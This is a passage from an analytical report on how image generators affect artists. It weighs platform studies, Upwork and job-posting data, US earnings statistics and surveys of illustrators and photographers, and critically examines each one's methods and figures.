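Lin also found no clear change in the price of premium downloads, the high-resolution copies that some artists sell. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring income, but it covers only 252 artists, and prices alone don't show how many copies they sold.

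On Pixiv, illustrators clearly lost viewers because of AI images, and the losses were largest in the series that attracted the most AI images. Illustrators also posted less, but it is harder to establish whether losing viewers was the reason. If it were the only reason, the illustrators who lost the most viewers should have cut back the most, but the link between AI images and uploads within a series was weak. Some illustrators may also have been protesting, or leaving before the competition affected them, as many contributors did on the stock marketplace that announced it would admit AI images.

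Leaving a site and losing viewers affect an artist's income differently. An artist who stops posting on DeviantArt but keeps her Instagram account has chosen to give up one way to reach customers, and she can go back. But posting more won't bring back a third of an artist's viewers if other people are posting fifteen AI images a month in the same series.

Artists who protest by hiding their work from AI developers also hide it from clients. Lin notes that games and animation companies look for staff on DeviantArt, that students use it for their portfolios, and that the best-known artists can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month there. Hiding work probably hurts newcomers most, because they have no reputation to bring clients to them directly.

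Artists on the Chinese site LOFTER posted 40% to 50% less after it introduced an image generator, according to a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose that Lin describes. Their output stayed down even after the site removed the generator.

### Artists who adopted generators

Some artists adopted image generators, and their results look much better. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than four million works by over 50,000 people on one of the largest art-sharing sites. They identified about 5,800 adopters, mainly from tags and titles that mentioned AI.

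Adopters posted about 50% more works in the month they started using a generator and about twice as many as usual the month after. Their output later settled at around 25% above its level before adoption. Viewers also seemed to like the work more. About 2% of views led to a favourite before adoption, and 3% did six months after.

Favourites per view can rise while total favourites fall. If a picture's views drop from 1,000 to 600 and its rate rises from 2% to 3%, its favourites fall from 20 to 18. The rate could also rise because AI pictures reach a smaller audience that already likes AI art. Zhou and Lee's measure can't distinguish these cases from a real gain in popularity.

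If AI images draw favourites away from artists who had not adopted a generator, as the Pixiv results suggest they might, comparing adopters with those artists overstates how much the adopters gained. Adopters may also have been in an unusually productive period that would have raised their output anyway, but Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and concluded that it did not explain their results.

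Lin found a similar rise in output on DeviantArt, where established artists who adopted AI posted 55% to 60% more. New artists who joined to post AI images published far more than earlier newcomers, but their works received fewer downloads on average.

Artists earn more from extra output only if someone buys it. Most illustrators are short of paid work, so finishing pictures faster mainly helps those with clients waiting. None of these studies measured whether artists who adopted image generators earned more.

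**Originality.** Zhou and Lee used software to describe the subject of each picture and measured how much each description differed from those of earlier works. After artists adopted a generator, their subjects became more alike on average, although their most unusual subjects became somewhat more unusual. Their visual styles also became more alike on average, and their most unusual styles became less unusual.

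Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 digital artists until the end of 2023 to see who produced the most original subjects. AI users produced more original works in total than similar artists who did not use AI, but only because they made many more pictures, each of which became less likely to be original. Among artists who adopted AI, the top tenth produced nearly 35% of the original works before generators arrived. This share rose after Midjourney came out, then fell to about 23% by late 2023. Among artists who did not use AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30%.

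A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. An artist makes ten pictures a month, two of them original. With a generator she makes twenty, three of them original. She makes more original work, but a randomly chosen picture of hers is now original 15% of the time instead of 20%. Another artist, who doesn't use a generator, still makes two original pictures a month, but they are harder to find among everyone else's additional work. On a site where attention leads to income, this amounts to dilution even if the most original art is getting better.

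### Separate pages and upload caps

Kim and colleagues suggest two ways sites could protect artists from losing attention. Sites could give human-made work its own pages, so that people looking for it don't have to search through AI images, and limit how many pictures each account can upload.

Upload caps would affect AI users far more than most artists, because half of the established illustrators on Pixiv averaged no more than one post a month. New AI accounts averaged 15, and they posted more than 20 in about a fifth of the months they were active. If a site had 1,000 AI accounts, with 800 posting five pictures a month and 200 posting 56, the average would be close to Pixiv's. A cap of 20 a month would cut their total by nearly half, from 15,200 pictures to 8,000, without affecting the 800 accounts that post five.

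A much lower cap would affect people who draw. The most productive 1% of illustrators on Pixiv post more than 12 pictures a month, and they had already cut back the most. AI users could also get around a cap by opening more accounts, so the site would have to check for duplicate accounts. Adobe Stock has a similar remedy, limiting uploads each week.

Separate pages for AI images would help artists most if viewers prefer human work but have trouble finding it. The bookmark figures suggest that many people on Pixiv were content with either kind, and a separate page won't bring back viewers who like AI images just as much. It could even help AI images by giving their fans a convenient place to browse.

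Both kinds of page also depend on accurate labels. Pixiv asks people to declare AI images and checks with its own detection software, while other users report pictures with telltale errors such as six-fingered hands. These errors have become rarer as generators have improved. Sites would also have to decide where to put a picture that an artist painted by hand over a generated sketch.

In May 2023, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how it filters AI images. The study by Kim and colleagues ends before then, so it provides no evidence on whether the changes brought viewers back to human artists. Pixiv may hesitate to go further if AI images bring it more advertising revenue and premium subscriptions.

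Neither remedy would do much for artists who leave because they object to AI training. Artists on DeviantArt kept protesting after the site changed its default. Even a complete ban doesn't satisfy everyone. Peukert and colleagues mention the site Graffiti Kingdom, where artists who stayed posted more after it banned AI image tools, but those worried about copyright posted less.

Paying contributors and barring AI training on their pictures may be a better way to keep them contributing. In October 2022 Unsplash launched Unsplash+, a subscription service that does both. Contributors whose work had been in the 2020 release were three times as likely to join as other contributors. They were also already more active photographers, so the site may have been more willing to accept them. Still, many of the people with the most reason to object were willing to keep supplying pictures on those terms.

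## Freelance hiring and national earnings data

Clients use freelance platforms such as Upwork to hire people for short remote jobs, including logos, product pictures and illustrations. A client who starts using an image generator can stop hiring there the same day. Employers change more slowly because an employee's contract is ongoing and covers many tasks, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* Any replacement of artists by AI should therefore appear on the platforms first. Studies of platforms find less image work after 2022, but US national statistics show no clear fall in artists' earnings up to 2024.

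### Job posts for image work

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs clients posted on a large global platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Clients tag each post with the skills they want, and the researchers used software to group tags that often appear together. Two of the groups, graphic design and 3D modelling, involve making images. The comparison group is data entry, audio work and video work, which the researchers call manual-intensive.

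After the first image generators opened to the public in July 2022, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to the comparison group. The journal version, *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), gives the same figure. The paper's averages show where it comes from. In a typical country, weekly posts for graphic design fell by about 30%, but posts in the comparison group also fell, by about 14%. Dividing what was left of one by what was left of the other gives:

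0.70 ÷ 0.86 = 0.81, a relative fall of about 19%

The paper's more exact estimate for graphic design is 18.5%. Much of the 30% fall was a slump across the platform.

Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other statistical methods. The percentages below come from converting their logarithmic estimates.

| Method | Graphic design | 3D modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Main difference-in-differences estimate | −18% | −16% |
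| Method for counts | −12% | −12% |
| Method that lets the effect vary between groups and over time | −17% | −3% |
| Comparison group weighted to match earlier trends | −16% | −16% |

The graphic design result is robust. The 3D modelling result is less certain, because one method finds a fall so small that it could easily be due to chance. If the researchers end their data at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the overall fall is 13%, so most of the drop happened within about four months.

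The size of the loss is less certain than the table suggests. The paper also lists each kind of work as a share of all posts. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of posts before July 2022 to 30.2% afterwards, and the comparison group rose from 12.2% to 13.5%, because writing and coding posts declined. By that measure, image work lost only about 1% relative to the comparison group.

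The main estimate of 17% is larger because it gives every country and every kind of work the same weight. Audio jobs, about 1% of posts, count as much as data entry, which has nearly nine times as many. Audio and video's shares of posts also rose by more than a fifth, so part of the 17% may reflect a boom in video. Demirci and colleagues say their results hold when they add the countries together, which is hard to reconcile with the shares. An illustrator bidding for work from anywhere in the world cares about the total number of jobs, and 17% is probably too high for that measure.

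Other problems could make the estimated loss too small. For example, some clients may have begun to automate data entry too, which would reduce work in the comparison group.

Clients on this platform hired someone for as few as a quarter of their posts, so the 17% drop in posts doesn't directly measure lost work. Freelancers lost less than 17% of their work if the posts that disappeared came mostly from people who were only testing the market, and more if they came from regular clients.

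### What image workers earned on Upwork

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, used work histories from Upwork profiles, rather than job posts, to follow freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out, the number of jobs that writers, editors and proofreaders started each month fell 2% and their earnings fell 5.2%, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations.

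The researchers analyzed image generators separately, using data on about 81,000 freelancers. They compared people who offered design, image editing or art with people in other occupations, excluding writers. After April 2022, the image workers started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less.

The 2.1% figure probably understates the loss of jobs. Most freelancers start no job in most months, so the researchers used a formula that can handle zeros. For large numbers it behaves like a logarithm and its results convert to percentages, but near zero a change of 0.021 means roughly 0.02 fewer jobs a month. The average freelancer in the study started one job every two or three months, so that is a fall of about 4% to 6%. The results for freelance writers show the same gap. The headline figure is 2%, but their chance of starting a job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which the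 paper puts at about 10% of the starting level. The formula also makes the percentage for earnings uncertain.

Freelancers in the study earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so the average loss of 5.2% was around $10 a month. For most of them, the site was a sideline or a place where they had once found a job.

Hui and colleagues measure the effect of image generators from April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2. Demirci and colleagues date the first release to the general public to 20 July. If few clients could use a generator between April and July, Hui and colleagues' estimate includes three months of near-normal business and so understates the effect. The early start also leaves at most four months of data from before the change, too few to say much about whether image workers and other freelancers had been following the same trend. Hui and colleagues partly address this by comparing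 image workers with themselves a year earlier, and the results hold.

The data include only profiles that were still active in April 2023. They leave out freelancers who had already closed their accounts because they had run out of work, so the true loss was probably larger. The data also can't separate a drop in demand from a drop in supply, because a designer who stopped bidding out of discouragement looks the same as one whose clients left.

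Freelancers who had earned more on the platform before the generators arrived lost more, although skilled people usually come through a change in technology better than beginners. For image work, the paper reports an extra loss of 1.1% of jobs and 3.3% of income for each 1% of additional past earnings. That can't be right as stated, because a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another would then have lost most of her work. The researchers probably measured past earnings on a logarithmic scale, in which case someone who had earned twice as much lost roughly an extra 0.8% of jobs and 2.3% of income.

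By other measures, the pattern is weaker and often within the range of chance, and the paper calls its evidence suggestive. The researchers' later article for Brookings states the finding more firmly than the results support. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Newcomers who get no jobs have none to lose, so in a market where most people have no work in most months, any fall in demand will affect the people who were working.

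Other explanations matter more for artists. Weaker freelancers may have used generators to close the quality gap with better freelancers. Better freelancers also charged more per job and did not cut their prices much, so they had the most to lose when a cheap alternative appeared.

### Skill and price on Upwork up to 2026

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), the longest study of Upwork, examines whether clients still consider a freelancer's record. Siddiq and Zhang tracked 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They divided each profile into four parts: self-description, education and past employment, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. For every quarter, they used these parts to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win. They then split the prediction among the parts with the Shapley value, the averaging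 formula that Wang and colleagues proposed for dividing royalties.

After ChatGPT came out, the contribution of the three parts that describe skill fell by 7.8% in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with an occupation with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year of data, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%.

The four parts fell partly because they have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, and contracts in the most exposed occupations fell by 7%. The rise in price is more informative.

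Siddiq and Zhang therefore also tested the idea by measuring how much a strong profile helps freelancers win contracts. That advantage shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, and by about 10% more in the final year. Work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, but the shift was clear only in the final year, when it was about 8%. As a check, the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times. For the final year, the advantage narrowed at least as much in about a sixth of the shuffles as it did with the real scores, so that result alone is not strong. Only 0.5% of the shuffles produced both the narrowing and the shift to cheaper freelancers.

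If clients came to treat illustrators this way, a long portfolio would bring in less work, and experienced illustrators would have to compete on price with beginners. The study can't show whether this has happened, because its scores measure exposure to language models. Translation scores 0.80, the highest value, while illustration scores 0.05 and graphic design 0.00. The researchers therefore treat illustrators and designers as almost unaffected by AI and include them in the comparison group for translators and writers.

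If image generators did take work from illustrators, the study's comparison group was also losing work, so the study understates the harm to the exposed occupations. It is useful to artists for its findings on nearby trades and for showing that the effects kept growing more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Like Hui and colleagues, Siddiq and Zhang have no record of people who closed their accounts.

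### Artists' earnings in US national statistics

Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, asked whether artistic occupations with high exposure to AI did worse than those with low exposure, using data from 2017 to 2024. Employers' reports to the government count payroll jobs. The American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, also includes the self-employed. The third source, a Gallup panel that surveys the same workers repeatedly, records how people use AI.

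Earnings in occupations more exposed to AI did not fall. Makridis reports in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that the estimates from employers' data are slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the household survey, artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, and part of that gain faded in 2024. Employment in some highly exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but this result depends on how Makridis sets up the analysis.

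W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Makridis saying that "the standard errors were high", so a result "too uncertain to distinguish from zero" would also fit a modest loss. He adds that the research covers only the early days of generative AI.

Hours changed more clearly than earnings in the household survey, where artists in exposed occupations began working longer in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that AI leads people to try more versions and coordinate more without being paid more for it. But ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain much of a rise that began that year.

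A simpler explanation may be that the survey records a person's total pay and usual weekly hours across all her jobs. An illustrator who lost £200 a week in commissions and made it up with two café shifts would report the same earnings and longer hours. If this were common, it would produce the pattern Makridis found, but his figures can't show whether it is.

The exposure index scores come from a 2024 study that rated how much of each occupation's work language models could do or help with. Music directors and composers score about 0.70, art directors around 0.50, craft artists about 0.27 and dancers 0.04. These ratings are sensible for chatbots, and they include tasks such as helping a painter write a grant application or a social media caption. The index was not designed to measure whether software can produce the picture.

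Inaccurate AI exposure scores could seriously distort a study of visual artists' earnings. Suppose composers have high scores and keep earning $50,000 a year, while illustrators have low scores but see their earnings fall from $50,000 to $45,000 as clients switch to image generators. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that exposure to AI raises earnings by $5,000, when composers gained nothing and AI lowered illustrators' earnings.

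The scores also depend heavily on which version of the measure a paper uses. Special effects artists and animators score 0.54 in Makridis and 0.05 in Siddiq and Zhang, though both took their ratings from the same 2024 study. Siddiq and Zhang count only tasks whose completion time a language model alone could halve, while Makridis uses a looser measure that includes tasks a language model could assist with. Neither score helps much in judging how video generators affect animators.

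Demirci and colleagues avoided this problem by picking out the jobs that consist of making images, because the index they used for writing and coding did not cover image generators.

National statistics also group together people whose markets have little in common. A painter who sells canvases through a gallery and an illustrator who draws beer labels both count as fine artists, so they get the same score and go into the same average. If illustrators' incomes fell by a fifth and painters' incomes did not change, the category's average would fall by about a tenth, or less if painters outnumber illustrators.

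### Two hundred thousand lost creative jobs

In September 2026, the economics writer Joseph Politano gave a much gloomier figure, calculating that the US had lost more than 200,000 creative-industry jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last twelve months (Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*). He compared this with the job losses in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Two days later, the technology site Futurism blamed AI in the headline of its report (Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*).

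Politano was more careful, writing that it is extremely hard to prove how many of the losses AI caused, partly because media companies say little about their use of it. His best evidence is that every part of the industry that makes digital products was losing jobs while live entertainment was growing. AI would produce that pattern, but so would people spending more of their time on social media, which Politano also mentions.

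Few of the lost jobs belonged to illustrators or painters. Nearly half were in film and sound recording, and more than 70,000 were in publishing. About 30,000 were in other fields, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*, employment in film and video production peaked at 289,000 in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and has recently been about 100,000 lower. The bureau names several strikes since 2023 as a cause of the decline.

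Axios (2026) reported in September that the broader US information sector, which also includes telecoms and data processing, had lost 370,000 jobs, about 12%, since its 2022 peak. It listed as causes the end of the streaming boom, mergers, film production moving abroad and cuts to staff hired in a rush after the pandemic. Because of that hiring bubble, any count that starts at the 2022 peak will show a fall whatever happens next.

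California lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. Film, television and sound shrank by almost 30%. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) presents these losses under the heading "But Not Because of AI".

AI may have played some part. Publishing was shrinking long before 2022, but Politano notes that graphic design had been fairly stable until its recent downturn. Design, a small part of his total, is the only part where AI images are an obvious possible cause.

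Wilkins adds that jobs with independent artists also fell sharply. These payroll figures count people employed by independent artists, such as studio assistants, and leave out the artists themselves unless they are on their own payroll, so the drop is not direct evidence about illustrators.

Job losses in film can indirectly lower illustrators' earnings. Storyboard artists who lose studio jobs because of a strike or a merger may start bidding for the same freelance work as illustrators and drive down rates. An economist looking only at freelance earnings could easily mistake this drop for an effect of AI.

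### Job postings for creative staff

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Adobe reads this as a sign that AI is redistributing creative work without replacing the people who do it.

The 8% difference between the two counts is weak evidence. The first count came from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but Adobe had to use the data company Revelio Labs for the second because Indeed changed its policy. Two sources that collect postings differently could easily disagree by 8% on the same day. Hiring in April may also differ from hiring in September for seasonal reasons, and Adobe itself says that a posting is not a hire.

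Medium-sized and large companies posted 64% of the jobs in the first count and 69% in the second. If Adobe's totals are right, postings by small businesses and sole traders fell by roughly 7%, from about 3,800 to 3,500, while the total rose. The change of source makes this fall as doubtful as the headline figure, but it fits what some creative professionals told Adobe, that they were making fewer pictures for social media because clients now generate them. Small firms that need an occasional picture give freelance illustrators much of their routine work, and they rarely post a salaried job for it.

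### Why the platform and national data disagree

Much of the disagreement between platform studies and national earnings data disappears when their results are put on the same scale. For example, an illustrator might earn $25,000 a year, including $2,400 from Upwork, the average for freelancers in Hui and colleagues' study. A 5.2% fall in her Upwork income would reduce her total income by $125, or 0.5%, which is too little for any household survey to detect. A platform study can therefore find a real effect of this size while national data correctly show almost no change.

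It is harder to tell whether her other clients are leaving too. If they are, several features of national data would hide the loss for some time.

A job on a freelance platform is usually one task with one deliverable, while an in-house designer might spend a week making social media pictures, briefing a printer and checking proofs. If an image generator takes over the pictures, she still has a job, and what her employer reports to the government stays the same, though the company may not replace her when she leaves. A freelancer who drew the pictures the designer had no time for loses all her work from that client.

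Payroll data leave out the self-employed, which is why Makridis prefers the household survey. But that survey classifies each person only by the job where they work the most hours. An illustrator who takes a shop job for three days a week and draws for two is counted as a shop worker, so her lost commissions no longer count as an artist's loss.

Average earnings can rise even when every illustrator is worse off, because those who leave the field are no longer counted. Suppose four illustrators earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $60,000, an average of $30,000. Clients start using generators, and everyone's income falls by a tenth. The lowest earner gives up and takes another job. The other three now earn $18,000, $27,000 and $54,000, an average of $33,000, which is 10% higher than before.

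Platform data have this problem too, since freelancers who close their accounts drop out of both Upwork studies. The effect is milder there because a freelancer who keeps her profile but wins no work stays in the sample with zero contracts. Demirci and colleagues avoid the problem because they count job posts.

The data from Demirci and colleagues end in July 2023, those from Hui and colleagues in April 2023, and those from Makridis in 2024. Clients have had far better image generators since then. The only platform study with data into 2026 rates illustrators as unexposed to AI, and the 2026 job counts don't separate work that image generators can do from work they can't. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the period when substitution should be strongest, though artists' reports of lost income fill some of that gap.

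### What large or small substitution would look like

The table lists what each source should show if AI images were replacing much of artists' paid work, and what it should show if they were replacing very little.

| Source | Large substitution | Small substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Posts for image jobs on platforms | Keep falling relative to other work as generators improve | Drop briefly, then follow the rest of the platform |
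| Freelancers' earnings | Fall, and prices fall as well as the number of jobs | Follow other freelancers' earnings |
| Payroll jobs | Hold up at first, then shrink in design teams with no strike or merger to blame | Follow the wider industry |
| Average earnings in household surveys | Could stay flat if low earners leave | Stay flat |
| Number of people whose main job is art | Falls | Stays steady |
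| Job postings | Fall first among small employers and for junior roles | Steady across employers |

Makridis's main result, flat average earnings, appears in both columns, so it can't distinguish between them. His finding that employment may have weakened in some exposed occupations would be more useful if the exposure scores were accurate for visual artists.

The early platform results fit the left-hand column better. Hui and colleagues found that image workers' losses were still growing when their data ended, and posts for image jobs had fallen further by July 2023 than by November 2022. If clients had tried the new tools and then gone back to people, the losses would have shrunk. But the data cover only a year, around the time of the first generators, so they can't show how many clients have left since.

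Existing data allow a better test. Siddiq and Zhang's contract data run to March 2026 and include illustrators, designers and photographers, so a researcher could score each category by how well an image generator does the work and repeat the analysis. For national earnings, a better test would require tax records that follow the same artists from year to year, including those who stop calling themselves artists.

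## What artists report in surveys

The studies that measured freelance image work stop in 2023, but surveys of artists about AI continue into 2026. Across these surveys, between 12% and 58% of respondents report losing work or income to AI. None of the surveys used a random sample, and their questions differed, so an average of the results would mean little. They are more useful for what artists report about fees, briefs and deadlines, which payment records rarely capture.

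### Illustrators in the UK

The Society of Authors, a trade union for writers, translators and illustrators, ran an early survey in January 2024. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% of the illustrators who replied had lost work to generative AI. Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing* adds that 37% of these illustrators said AI had reduced the value of their income. The union approached its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 replies, a response rate of at most about 6%.

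The Association of Illustrators, the profession's trade body, reported that the share of respondents who had lost work because a client chose AI rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026. The 2026 survey had 549 respondents, according to *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. More than half had earned less from illustration over the previous twelve months, and 22% had lost more than half of that income. Both figures include losses from any cause, and the Association cautioned that a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets were also hurting illustrators.

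Among respondents who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate its value, over half had lost at least £2,500 in twelve months, 40% at least £5,000, and almost a quarter at least £10,000. The median loss was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, equivalent to five to ten routine jobs at £500 each. Even if everyone who had lost work could estimate its value, only about 11% of all respondents would have reported losing £10,000 or more.

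The Association of Illustrators' questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, described AI's harms before asking about them. On the opening page, the trade body told illustrators that some colleagues were already seeing changed briefs, lower fees, shorter deadlines, AI images in commissions and imitation of their style. An illustrator who has just read that list is more likely to blame AI for a job that fell through. The Association also said it would use the answers for campaigning and asked people to share the questionnaire. It invited illustrators unaffected by AI too, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

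The rise from 32% to 46% is too large to be chance, since random variation in the 2026 sample of 549 is about four percentage points either way. A change in who answered could still explain it. The 2025 figure appears to come from a survey of about 5,000 people, nine times as many as in 2026. If the share of illustrators who had lost work was 32% in both years, but those who had lost work were 1.8 times as likely as the others to answer in 2026, the second survey would show 46%.

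If the two groups were comparable, the increase would mean that about one in five illustrators unaffected in 2025 lost work to AI for the first time within a year, which would be a fast spread. But the question covers any work an illustrator has ever lost to AI, so the share tends to rise every year even if clients switch to AI at a steady pace.

The results also depend on which illustrators took part. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. The overall figure was 46%, which implies that about 42% of respondents put themselves in the first group. If only 20% had done so, the overall figure would have been 41%. The gap may exist because marginalised illustrators get more of the small, routine jobs that clients now generate with AI, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

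### Photographers in the UK

Photographers and illustrators compete with image generators for some of the same clients, and the photographers' trade body has asked about AI more often. In September 2024, 30% of respondents to the Association of Photographers' survey said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* puts the share at 58% by February 2025. *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, by Isabelle Doran, gives a smaller increase of "21 per cent" over the same five months, which would bring the share to 51% at most. The discrepancy is odd because Doran runs the Association.

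The share of photographers who had lost commissioned work was 58% again in January 2026, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). About 600 people replied, a fifth of the membership, and their average loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900 in a year. The £34,900 loss is nearly three times UK visual artists' median self-employment earnings in CREATe's survey.

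That average may come from very few people. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", two amounts that can't both be right. The dollar figure fits a total of £1.012 million, which is almost exactly 29 times the £34,900 average. If only 29 photographers gave a figure, one of them could have changed the average a lot. For example, 28 losses of £20,000 and one of £450,000 would produce nearly the same average.

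PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* (2026) gives a much larger total, £104.7 million. This is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by all 3,000 members, which assumes that every member lost that amount. Yet 42% of respondents had not reported losing any commissions, and the membership includes students, assistants, agents and businesses.

The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) found that respondents' income had gone up by 10%. The trade body's press release wrongly announced that members' income was down by 142%. That figure was the rise in the average reported loss.

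A photographer can report both rising income and a large loss to AI, because she measures the loss against what she thinks she would have earned. If she made £60,000 last year and £66,000 this year, she can report losing £35,000 if she believes she would have made £101,000 without AI. The 10% rise may also come from a change in who responded, since photographers who had gone out of business by 2026 would be less likely to answer.

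The Association reported a 65% fall in the number of commissioned images its members licensed, from about 1.8 million to 628,000. The average per person fell 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 170 people answered this question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, so part of the 65% fall reflects fewer replies. A 54% fall would still be severe, but a few photographers who license tens of thousands of images could account for much of it.

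### Surveys in Japan and the United States

The Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 replies to an online survey of manga artists, illustrators and other creative professionals. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports that 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income to AI over the past year and 2.7% had lost more than half, so 12% had lost at least a tenth. If each person's percentage loss counts equally, these losses average between 2.3% and 7.4% of income across all respondents. This average excludes losses smaller than 10% and any gains.

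The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators in March and April 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% said generative AI had reduced their income in the past year, 9% said their income had increased, and 49% reported no change. A fifth of those with lower income, or about 4% of all respondents, said their sales had at least halved.

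For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) screened respondents more carefully than the trade bodies did. They recruited 35 of their 378 participants through a professional convention and trusted contacts. The other 343 responded to invitations on social media and had to show evidence of their work, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link. Most participants lived in the United States, and three-quarters made their living mainly from art. Overall, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% were neutral.

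Checking portfolios keeps out impostors, but it doesn't make the sample representative of artists. The researchers invited people to a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge may have attracted those with the strongest negative views. In their sample, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it for work.

| Survey | Replies | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
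| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 creative professionals | Losing at least 10% of income to AI in a year | 12% |
| Nikkei and Freelance Association | About 300 visual creators in Japan | Lower income because of AI in a year | 22% |
| Society of Authors, 2024 | 787, including writers and translators | Losing work to AI | 26% of illustrators |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | Losing work because a client chose AI | 46% |
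| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly in the US | AI had diminished their income | 54% |
| Association of Photographers, 2026 | About 600 members | Losing commissioned work to AI | 58% |

### Why the figures run from 12% to 58%

The surveys at the top and bottom of the table asked about different things. The 58% includes photographers who lost even one job to an image generator, even if they have been busy since, while the 12% includes Japanese illustrators only if their income fell by at least a tenth in the past year.

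Wording can make as much difference within one survey. Jiang and colleagues found that 54% of participants thought AI had diminished their income, but 90% thought it had diminished their opportunities to earn. In the Nikkei survey, 40% of those with lower income said clients had replaced their work with AI, which is only about 9% of all participants.

In the Society of Authors' survey, however, more illustrators reported a fall in the value of their income than reported losing work, presumably because a client can cut a fee without cancelling the job.

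The two Japanese surveys asked similar questions but got different results, 12% and 22%. The League's figure excludes losses below 10%, and its respondents included people outside the visual arts. Nikkei's survey was small enough that chance alone could shift its result by nearly five percentage points in either direction.

Self-selection, in which people decide whether to answer, creates more uncertainty than chance does. About 350 of the 600 photographers who replied had lost commissioned work. If none of the other 2,400 members had, the true share of all members would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%. The real figure is surely in between, but the survey alone can't narrow it much further.

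Collecting more replies doesn't correct for self-selection. The Freelance League's almost 25,000 responses give a very precise picture of the people who answered, but if unhappy artists were twice as likely to take part, they would still be overrepresented. A random sample of 500 artists would be more reliable.

The trade bodies have an interest in large figures because they use the surveys to lobby the government. In January 2026, five of them published a joint campaign report that drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The New Publishing Standard criticised a survey of comics creators that two of the same organisations had helped to shape, calling its report "better at describing distress than diagnosing its causes". The criticism applies to most of these surveys. But campaigning can't explain the whole range of figures, because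 the Freelance League also campaigns for stricter AI rules and its survey produced the lowest one.

Companies that sell AI tools report more optimism among creatives. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 2,000 creatives in the US, UK and Japan, most of whom were undecided about AI but optimistic about their own future. Adobe counts people who make money from online content as creatives, and many of them never depended on commissions that clients could now replace with AI-generated work. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the artists in Makridis's research on Gallup data who used AI did so mostly for early ideas, drafts and basic tasks. His findings on job satisfaction and burnout changed with the definition of "artist".

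### How an artist can know why a client never called

Artists who lose work to AI usually just stop hearing from a client. If a brewery that used to email an illustrator every spring doesn't email this year, it may have generated the label with AI, hired someone cheaper, reused an old drawing or stopped making the beer. Sometimes an art director tells her the reason, or she sees a label with obvious signs of AI. Otherwise she has to guess, and a survey records her guess as a fact about the client.

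Artists guessing why they have less work can easily blame AI too much. One illustrator interviewed by Creative Boom attributed the shortage of work to "a combination of AI and the economy". Another, Juliana Castro, had a quiet start to 2025 but was fully booked by the second half. If a researcher had asked her in March, she might reasonably have blamed AI for a gap that closed by itself. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, illustrators who described emptier inboxes also mentioned magazines closing and publishers cutting budgets.

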